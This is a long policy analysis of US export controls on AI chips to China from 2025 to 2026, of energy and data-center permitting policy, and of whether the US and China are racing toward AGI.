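US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times in nine months. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell the H20 there, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses, and at the end of that month Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. In August Trump said Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue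 from China in return for the licenses. Beijing meanwhile discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a better chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue.

BIS carried this out in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15. Under the rule, BIS reviews applications to export the H200 and similar or weaker chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it must already have been on sale in the United States. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its TPP is also 15,832, almost seven times the H20's. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is well above both limits.

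| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2023 main threshold (TPP 4,800) | January 2026 limits for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below | Within |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Above | Within |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Above | Within |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | about 8,000 | Above | Outside |

The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, and that shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and keep out unauthorized remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing, and the new 25% tariff applies when they do. The tariff gives the government its share without a tax on exports, which the Constitution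 forbids.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

A Chinese developer that could not import an H100 could often rent one in a Malaysian data center. In November 2026 BIS tightened the controls again to restrict this kind of remote access. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced chips anywhere if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, including across linked data centers.

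The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, these chips would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations of a frontier training run, so the threshold applies to customers far smaller than a frontier developer. A data center that already served such a customer above the threshold has 90 days to get a license.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. In the same document, BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier. But both policies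 are based on the idea that controls on China have to cover third countries as well.

Commerce had come under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Commerce had been slow to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added, "I understand both sides of it." If Trump was right, the government delayed a security measure to protect a trade truce.

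Congress is trying to limit that discretion through the annual defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the final version on December 8, and it is on track to pass within days. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) describes three chip bills inside it. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act aims to stop diversion by having Commerce track where chips are. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law as of December 9. Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that H200 sales remain possible case by case.

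A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defense bill. The case for denying chips to China was much the same in 2026 as in 2025, but Nvidia had become a far weaker opponent of it, partly because of a scandal. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who US officials allege is a Chinese spy. He resigned in November, soon returned, and testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had approved the three bills shortly before the hearing.

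### Denial and export promotion

Supporters of denial want to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China. They argue that if the best models require enormous numbers of chips, and China can't make enough good ones, each chip sold to China eases the shortage holding back its developers. Those developers' models could help the Chinese military or find ways into computer systems, as Mythos can. American companies would buy most of the chips anyway, so the United States gains little by selling them to China. A larger lead over China could also give American developers time to be careful.

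Anthropic is the most prominent AI company in favor of restricting chip exports to China. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued after DeepSeek's success in January 2025 that export controls mattered more than ever. A year later, he compared selling H200 chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs chips itself, so restricting China's access also benefits its business.

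The position has support from both parties in Congress. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, leads the AI Overwatch Act. Senate Democrats pressed Trump on chip controls when Xi Jinping visited in September (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). At the December hearing, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of "putting America's national security at risk" for profit (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

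Supporters of export promotion think that American power comes from the rest of the world building on American technology. Developers write software for Nvidia's chips with its programming platform, CUDA, and switching is expensive. Supporters argue that if Chinese and other foreign developers stay on CUDA, the United States keeps influence over them and Nvidia earns money for its next design. If Washington shuts them out, Huawei gets a large protected market in which to improve chips that it can later sell to everyone else. Sacks made this case as Trump's AI adviser, measuring success by how much of the world runs on American chips and models. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack."

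Huang gave the Senate a more careful version in the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), which lists as principles that "the world's AI infrastructure" should use American technology and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The January rule is structured the same way. It holds back Blackwell and ties sales in China to sales in the US. Even on Huang's own account, Nvidia's interest isn't identical to the country's, because Nvidia profits whether its customers train American or Chinese models.

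Supporters of export controls and supporters of chip exports disagree mostly about timing and China's intentions. Someone who expects AI to transform military power within two or three years will care more about how many chips China has now than about losing market share in 2035. Huawei's progress matters more to someone with a longer time horizon. The case for selling chips to China also depends on China's willingness to keep relying on them. That looks doubtful, because Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips while developing their own, and Beijing has encouraged them to do both. Beijing has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20, which suggests that it would sometimes rather go without chips than rely on an American supplier. The case for exports is stronger in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, where governments have less ambition to make advanced chips and might otherwise buy them from Huawei.

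### Have the controls worked?

Chinese developers say the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in late 2025, its researchers wrote that it had less world knowledge than leading closed models because they had trained it with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of the team's computing power, while American rivals could devote far more to research. Developers may exaggerate a shortage to explain why they are behind. Still, their complaints are some evidence that the shortage is real, because the Chinese government would prefer to say that the controls have failed.

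Smuggling has clearly weakened US export controls on chips. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia technology to China, which the company denies. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules.

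Estimates of the total vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis now says that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about a million chips, or somewhat fewer if many are newer models that draw more power. If the estimate is right, the controls have failed to keep a very large amount of compute out of China. But buyers were willing to take legal risks and often pay a markup, which suggests that the controls made the chips scarce and that Chinese alternatives were not good enough.

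DeepSeek's R1 is the usual example of how limits on hardware can encourage efficiency. The company trained V3, the model R1 is based on, with 2,048 H800s, far fewer chips than American developers were using for their largest models. But the H800 was legal to export until October 2023, so R1 shows what a skilled team could do with chips that the first rule did not cover, and is much weaker evidence of what the same team could have done under the later rules.

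*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the response, drawing on policy documents, scientific papers, patents and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Around major American policy announcements, developers made more copies, or "forks," of language-model projects to work on. Forks rose by 0.143 per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones, and the gap was widest around the chip controls. After 2022, Chinese researchers also gave relatively more attention to compressing models and running them efficiently. Models that Chinese companies released openly, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, then spread among developers and scientists in both countries.

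The timing is consistent with US export controls having pushed Chinese developers toward efficient, open models, but this is only a correlation. Chinese policy had promoted open collaboration in software since at least 2015, and companies everywhere had commercial reasons to make models cheaper. These models are a problem for supporters of denying China advanced chips, because cheap models that anyone can download and adapt are hard to contain. Promoting exports of American chips may not solve the problem either, since developers can run Chinese models on them.

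China has replaced foreign chips with its own more slowly than Nvidia's warnings imply, at least for the best chips. Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories have to use older equipment that takes more steps and wastes more silicon, and they are short of high-bandwidth memory. Nonetheless, Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero, though by then Beijing was also discouraging purchases. The controls probably sped up an existing policy. Jin and colleagues point out that technological self-reliance was a priority in China's five-year plans from 2016.

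The evidence is strongest for the controls on chipmaking equipment, because they rest on a real monopoly and a machine the size of a bus is harder to smuggle than a server. The chip controls have hindered and delayed Chinese developers, as those developers report, but loopholes, smuggling and policy changes have made the effects smaller than the written rules suggest. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without any controls, and how far ahead American developers are is a separate dispute.

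### Strict rules for chips, voluntary ones for models

Supporters of both chip strategies say they serve national security. Huang told the committee that winning the AI competition was "imperative for our national security." Scott opened the same hearing by saying that "our national security was jeopardized," referring to Nvidia's sales. Within a single year, the government has used the argument both to loosen and to tighten chip controls. BIS's January rule made it easier to sell chips to China, and BIS exempted it from Trump's order to cut regulations because its "primary direct benefit is to improve national security." Ten months later, BIS cited national security when it made chips harder to rent. The national-security framing committed officials to staying ahead in AI but left them to choose between nearly opposite ways of doing so.

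The administration has consistently regulated chip exports more heavily than the release of AI models in the United States. A company needs a license, a certified sales ratio, a screened customer and a test by an independent American laboratory to send an H200 chip to China, but it needs no federal license to release a frontier model in the United States, where federal testing before release is voluntary. The main exception so far, the June 2026 order to Anthropic, also relied on export-control law. Although the administration told technology companies it would remove barriers to AI, it now asks data centers in Malaysia to trace the ownership of their customers.

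The threat-based frame helps explain this difference, because in that frame the danger is abroad. Law and politics also explain some of it. The Export Control Reform Act let BIS skip the usual notice and comment period in both January and November, whereas a general domestic licensing system for models would need a new statute. Foreign buyers also can't vote in American elections, although Nvidia has had plenty of influence on their behalf. Finally, nobody has a measure of a model's danger that is as simple as a chip's TPP, which anyone can work out from a data sheet.

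The AI Diffusion Rule briefly required licenses for model weights as well as chips. When BIS extended the chip controls to remote access in November 2026, it deleted the category for weights.

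## How did energy and data centers become part of the security argument?

The United States leads China in AI chips but generates less than half as much electricity and adds to its supply much more slowly. People who see AI as a race with China have therefore come to treat delays in power lines and building permits as a strategic weakness.

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, contrasts an American energy capacity that "has stagnated since the 1970s" with China's fast-growing grid. It is wrong about the United States, where power plants generated more than twice as much electricity in 2024 as in 1975. Demand did level off later, and *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, dates the stagnation in advanced economies to the past 15 years. The plan is right that China's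 grid is growing fast. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* forecast that demand would grow 5.5% in China that year and close to 2% in the United States.

### How much power AI needs

A data center with a one-gigawatt supply, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, can run some 700,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. In November 2026 the IEA projected that the world's data centers could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the present amount, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is an average of 114 gigawatts. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that it would be about 3% of world demand. The IEA also counted 93 large "AI factories" under construction, which will need about 50 gigawatts, as much as Great Britain uses at its peak.

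Even a 3% share is hard to manage because data centers cluster in a few places, and the grid there grows slowly. A developer can build a data center in two or three years, while a high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long. Equipment is also scarce. The newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* (currentclimatedp) gives waiting times of two to three years for transformers and five for gas turbines. Some developers want to avoid the grid by building power plants on site, but only 5.6 of the 70 gigawatts they have proposed are under construction.

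AI's need for energy does not depend on a rivalry with China. The IEA's head, Fatih Birol, said in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) that there is "no AI without energy" and that countries offering fast access to power would be ahead. The security argument adds a reason for the federal government to get involved and to set aside rules that other industries have to follow.

### Which rules Washington relaxed

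Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must study a project's environmental effects before approving it, funding it or leasing land for it. Agencies can skip most of this work for "categorical exclusions," types of action that normally do little harm. Builders who fill in wetlands need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers under the Clean Water Act. Agencies must also consult wildlife officials about projects that could harm endangered species. Five federal measures in 2025 dealt with these rules or with public support for AI infrastructure:

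| Measure | What it relaxed or sped up | Security reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI infrastructure order, January 14 | Use of Defense and Energy Department land; environmental reviews; grid connections | Keeping powerful AI from adversaries and avoiding dependence on foreign data centers |
| Trump's energy emergency, January 20 | Wetland permits and endangered-species consultations | Poor energy supply leaves the country vulnerable to "hostile foreign actors" |
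| AI Action Plan, July 23 (recommendations only) | Environmental reviews; use of federal land; plant retirements; grid connections | China's faster grid growth |
| Trump's data center permitting order, July 23 | Environmental reviews; wetland permits; use of federal and military land | Data centers are among the technologies "essential to national security" |
| Genesis Mission, November 24 | No permitting rule | A "race for global technology dominance" |

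### Biden's conditions

President Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) six days before leaving office. The order directed the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites on their land and lease them to AI companies, which would aim to have data centers running at full capacity by the end of 2027. Vice President Kamala Harris said in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* (2025) that the infrastructure would "safeguard our national security interests." Agencies still had to review each site, but they would do it faster by assigning dedicated staff and preparing one general study that the individual reviews could reuse.

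In return, Biden told the departments to write conditions into the leases wherever the law and the national interest allowed. Companies would have to:

- obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour
- pay all the costs, including new transmission lines and the government's environmental reviews
- meet security standards for their buildings, equipment and model weights
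- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to evaluate models developed or run at the site
- disclose their investors and limit the role of any whom the government considered a security risk
- buy a share of their advanced chips from American factories, or plan to

The hourly rule was strict because it barred a company from using surplus solar power bought at noon to offset gas power used at midnight. The evaluation clause was a modest form of AI regulation. It made cooperation with federal testers a condition of using federal land, so a company could avoid it by building on private land. Biden also promised, in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), that the program would not "impose any new costs on American families."

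The Trump administration kept the idea of using federal land for AI infrastructure. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Energy Department asked companies in April 2025 for ideas about building on its sites. In July Trump revoked Biden's order and replaced it with one that contained none of the lease conditions. A few of those conditions returned in weaker forms, but the clean-power requirement did not. The AI Action Plan recommended security standards for data centers that handle military and intelligence work, and it called for keeping adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure generally. Evaluations by the AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI, remained voluntary. In March 2026 several large technology companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to pay for the power their data centers need.

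### An emergency without wind or solar

Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office. His order, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), predicts that shortages will worsen because of the energy needed "to power the next generation of technology," though it never mentions AI. Trump told agencies to use emergency procedures for wetland permits and endangered-species consultations wherever the law allowed. He also told them to recommend using the Defense Production Act, or the federal power to take private land, if they thought it necessary.

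His definition of energy includes oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat and hydropower, but not wind or sunlight. That exclusion is hard to explain as a response to China. Solar panels and batteries made up about 80% of the generating capacity that American developers planned to add in 2025, partly because they are quick to install, and China's own expansion has been mostly solar and wind. Supporters of the order could answer that data centers need power at night and in calm weather, but that is a better reason to add gas and nuclear plants than to exclude the fastest-growing sources.

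The administration has also used national security as a reason to halt power projects. In December 2025 the Interior Department suspended work on five offshore wind farms, citing classified military concerns that included interference with radar. One was off Virginia, the state with the world's largest concentration of data centers. Federal judges let construction resume early in 2026.

Trump promised in July 2025 that the United States would build as much new electricity capacity as China that year, according to E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*. China had added more than 400 gigawatts in 2024, while American developers were planning about 64 gigawatts for 2025.

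The Energy Department also used emergency powers to keep old plants open. In May 2025 it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running days before it was due to close, and it has renewed the order repeatedly. The plant's owner reported a net cost of $80 million by the end of September. The AI Action Plan made this a general policy, urging the country to prevent the "premature decommissioning" of power plants. It also prioritized connecting "dispatchable" sources to the grid, meaning those operators can turn up or down on demand.

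### The July 2025 plan and permitting order

White House science director Michael Kratsios, David Sacks, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, in his second job as national security adviser, wrote the AI Action Plan, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. The law firm Goodwin (2025) quotes the plan's epigraph, in which Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national-security imperative.

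Trump turned part of the plan into binding instructions the same day with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts, along with the power lines, gas pipelines, turbines and chip factories that serve them. A project qualifies for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, or if it "protects national security." Any of four cabinet secretaries can designate a project that meets none of these tests. National security is the rationale for the whole program, but a company can qualify on spending or power demand without showing that its data center contributes to national security.

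Qualifying projects can receive federal loans, grants, tax incentives or promises to buy what they produce. Agencies are to presume that federal money covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger an environmental review. Trump also asked for new categorical exclusions and for access to FAST-41, a 2015 program that gives large projects a coordinated, public permitting schedule.

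Agencies have not adopted everything the plan suggested. The plan suggested a nationwide wetland permit that would cover sites large enough for a modern data center and let developers build without first notifying the Army Corps. In January 2026 the Corps instead named data centers in an existing permit for commercial buildings, which limits each project to half an acre of lost wetland.

Grid connections were harder still, because states and utilities control most of them. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to take charge of connecting very large users to the transmission system. States have traditionally regulated those connections, so granting the request would shift authority to Washington as well as speed up construction.

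Trump renewed the energy emergency in January 2026, warning of "stalling technological innovation" and worsening grid reliability (*Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy*, Federal Register, 2026). In February he told the Pentagon to sign long-term contracts for electricity from coal plants, presenting the plants' survival as a matter of national defense.

### The Genesis Mission and public support for AI

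In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump ordered the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and private companies' AI into one platform for research on subjects such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. He compared the mission in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, though it has little in common with the proposals for a crash program to build AGI. He gave the department 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one problem, if money was available. The department says it aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade (McKenzie, 2025).

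The program supports an argument that the AI Now Institute made earlier in 2025. It says that from the mid-2010s, technology companies used the race with China mostly to resist regulation, and that over the following years the race became a reason for the government to help them through investment, subsidies and easier construction. AI Now calls this the "AI arms race 2.0" and traces it to the Biden administration, whose national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued for treating economic strength as part of security. OpenAI lobbied for federal help with infrastructure and threatened to move its business abroad without it. AI Now notes that Biden's conditions on clean energy and security resembled ones OpenAI was willing to accept, and that Trump then dropped conditions and increased support. It warns that the leading companies could become "too strategically important" to fail.

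The official texts fit this account of what changed. Biden offered companies land at market value and asked for something in return, while Trump added loans and grants and asked for less. The texts are weaker evidence that the companies' lobbying caused the change.

A good reply to AI Now is that the shortages are real and building is slow for everyone. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a typical American power plant finished in 2023 began operating about five years after its developer requested a grid connection, and most of the projects waiting were solar, wind and batteries. Congress had already put time limits on environmental reviews in 2023, with little reference to AI, so permitting reform might well have continued without any talk of China.

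But this reply supports faster permits for all power projects more strongly than special treatment for data centers. Some of the worst delays also have nothing to do with permits. A company waiting five years for a gas turbine gains little from a shorter environmental review, and a data center on private land may not need a federal environmental review at all.

### Local opposition

Residents have had more success than federal regulators in stopping data centers. They object to noise, water use, the loss of farmland and, above all, higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion in American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Republicans made up 55% of the elected officials who had opposed projects.

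The complaint about bills has some basis. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, uses auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26, and utilities pass these costs on to customers. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 auction's cost to existing and expected data centers.

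National arguments have not always persuaded local governments. In October 2025 Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator who now represents an industry coalition, urged officials in Chandler, Arizona, to approve a data center. She cited Trump's AI Action Plan and warned that the federal government would soon override local decisions. The city council rejected the project unanimously in December.

Opposition to data centers has also become an election issue. In November 2025, Georgia Democrats campaigned on power bills and won two seats on the commission that regulates utilities, each with more than 60% of the vote. The next month, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers. Candidates in both parties took up the subject before the 2026 midterms, which Democrats won. The result alone can't show how much data centers mattered, because voters were also judging Trump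 and the overall cost of living.

Supporters of construction often reply that stopping data centers helps China, and some accuse opponents of serving Chinese interests. The accusation can mean that delay benefits China whatever the opponents intend, or that China is paying or directing them. Delay might help China if it reduced total American computing power, but a developer turned away by one county often builds in another. Proving that China is behind the opposition would require evidence of payments or instructions. Even if Chinese accounts spread criticism of data centers online, that would not show that they created it, and residents of Georgia or Arizona have their own reason to object if their power bills rise.

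## Are the United States and China in a race for AI?

People who say that the United States is in an AI race with China may mean several different things:

- The two countries compete in AI. This only requires that each wants customers, scientists, influence or military strength at the other's expense.
- Both countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. For this to be true, China as well as the United States would have to make getting there first a priority, and put enough money and computing power behind it.
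- Whoever gets there first will dominate for good. AGI would need a recognizable moment of arrival, and the leader would have to turn it into power faster than anyone else could copy it or defend against it.

Hardly anyone disputes that the United States and China compete in AI. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that AI would help China win the initiative in global technology. But signs of competition, such as a new Huawei chip, are much weaker evidence that China is racing to AGI, though people often cite them to argue that it is.

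It is also unclear what winning the race would mean. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what victory would look like. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military victory from economic victory. A government preparing for a war fought with AI would guard its best systems even from neutral countries, while one seeking economic supremacy would treat AI more like oil than like a nuclear weapon.

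### China's plans

China's main AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025. It aims to spread AI through industry, science, consumer products, public services and government, with a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. According to Transformer, the initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to help the economy and cope with demographic change. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence," but does not commit the country to a particular method. The Chinese term is also less loaded than the English one, since it can mean AI with many uses.

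At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi similarly told officials to concentrate on practical applications and self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software. He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI safe and controllable. China's leaders had heard of AGI by then, because the Politburo had told officials in April 2023 to take its development seriously and guard against the risks.

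Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor of AI governance, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. The advisers thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to reach it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution reached a similar conclusion in testimony to a House committee in April 2026. He said Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, health care and research, and that they especially prioritize robots. The one "Manhattan Project-like program" he describes in China aims to make the country's chip industry self-sufficient.

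Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. DeepSeek and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, say they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point toward superintelligence. But these companies have much less money than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

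The shortage of capital may be easing. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing unit, reports in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model that the company's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. But the Chinese government has not tried to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. The evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI and that the government supports them mainly for other reasons.

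### How far behind are Chinese models?

In June 2026 David Sacks estimated that China was six to nine months behind the United States. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) when it came out, but that it too lagged behind the best American models. Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written in the spring, put the gap at two or three months, down from 12–14 months.

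Other analysts measure the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, reported a gap of about 3%. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

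Estimates that Chinese AI models trail American ones by 3% and by eight months can both be right. Suppose the best American model answers 96% of a benchmark's questions correctly and the best Chinese model answers 93%. The difference in scores is about 3%, but the Chinese model makes 75% more mistakes. The gap in months is the time since American models first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. The faster AI is improving, the larger the difference in capability that a given number of months represents. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every eight months, a model eight months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leading model can, but if it doubles every four months, the same model can handle tasks only a quarter as long.

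The apparent gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 30 on which Kimi beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but only 12 on which it beat Fable 5. Moonshot picked the tests, so even these results probably overstate Kimi's relative performance. CAISI has no stake in Moonshot's or DeepSeek's sales, though it is part of the US government, which wants to be ahead. Its published comparison covers only publicly released models. American companies also have stronger models that they withhold or restrict, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so public tests probably understate the American lead.

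Measures of computing power favor the United States far more than benchmarks do. Chan told Congress that the United States would have a decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI." More chips let a company run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers, but they don't guarantee a better model today. Chinese developers have partly made up for their shortage of chips by using them more efficiently.

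China leads the United States on some measures of adoption. Developers download Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Graylin notes that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese. OpenRouter sells developers access to many companies' models, and its customers can easily switch to cheaper models. Neither figure covers the whole market, because the leading closed American models can't be downloaded and OpenRouter's count leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly. American companies also earn much more from their models than Chinese companies do.

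Another Chinese strength is its number of AI developers, which a comparison of only the best model from each country misses. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese developers. If one Chinese developer fails, another can take its place.

The best measure of the competition depends on the danger in question. For cyberattacks, it is the capability of each country's best models, including unreleased ones. Compute matters more for running millions of AI agents at once, and adoption matters more for influence over other countries. For late 2026, a reasonable estimate is that publicly available Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six to nine months, but that estimate does not cover unreleased models, compute or adoption.

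### Would the first to arrive stay ahead?

Graylin doubts that AGI has a finish line, because AI improves continuously along many dimensions and competitors copy successful methods. Anthropic's Mythos had a lead in hacking ability, but Graylin cites benchmarks on which GPT-5.5, which OpenAI offered to the public, did as well in cybersecurity shortly after Mythos appeared. Even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects that if American companies built superintelligence, Chinese companies would probably follow closely.

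The nuclear comparison has a weakness, however, because an atomic bomb did not help physicists design the next one, while AI already helps researchers build better AI. If that help grows fast enough, an eight-month lead could widen instead of closing. JPMorganChase warns that a system like Mythos could increase differences in capability "overnight," though it expects China to develop comparable technology.

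A temporary lead would matter most to a government willing to use it immediately. Graylin argues that an American lead in superintelligence might disappear within weeks or months unless the United States launched an all-out attack on China, which is untested. That could be too pessimistic, because a country can also use a lead to strengthen its defenses or bargain. Lasting dominance is possible, but it depends on AI improving itself rapidly, the country deploying it fast and rivals failing to respond. Nobody has seen all of these happen together.

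### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction" makes the best-known case against the story that the United States and China are in a race for AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as writing that the story "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction." He reasons that there can be no race if only one side wants to win. He thinks the strong version of the story is promoted almost entirely by people in the West, and that the AGI race that does exist is mainly among American companies.

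Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks it is dangerous that officials disagree about the stakes. Some expect superintelligence and want their country to get it first. Others think superintelligence is a fantasy but support some of the same policies, because they want to lead in an important but ordinary technology. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what the bombs could do.

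The stated ambitions of Alibaba and DeepSeek show that some people in China do want AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger when applied to the Chinese government, whose policies don't resemble an AGI program.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also deny that a race is under way. Rendall and colleagues, including both of them, agree in a 2026 paper on the "triple risk" of an AI race. They point out that neither country has adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that a government determined to win would not have allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China.

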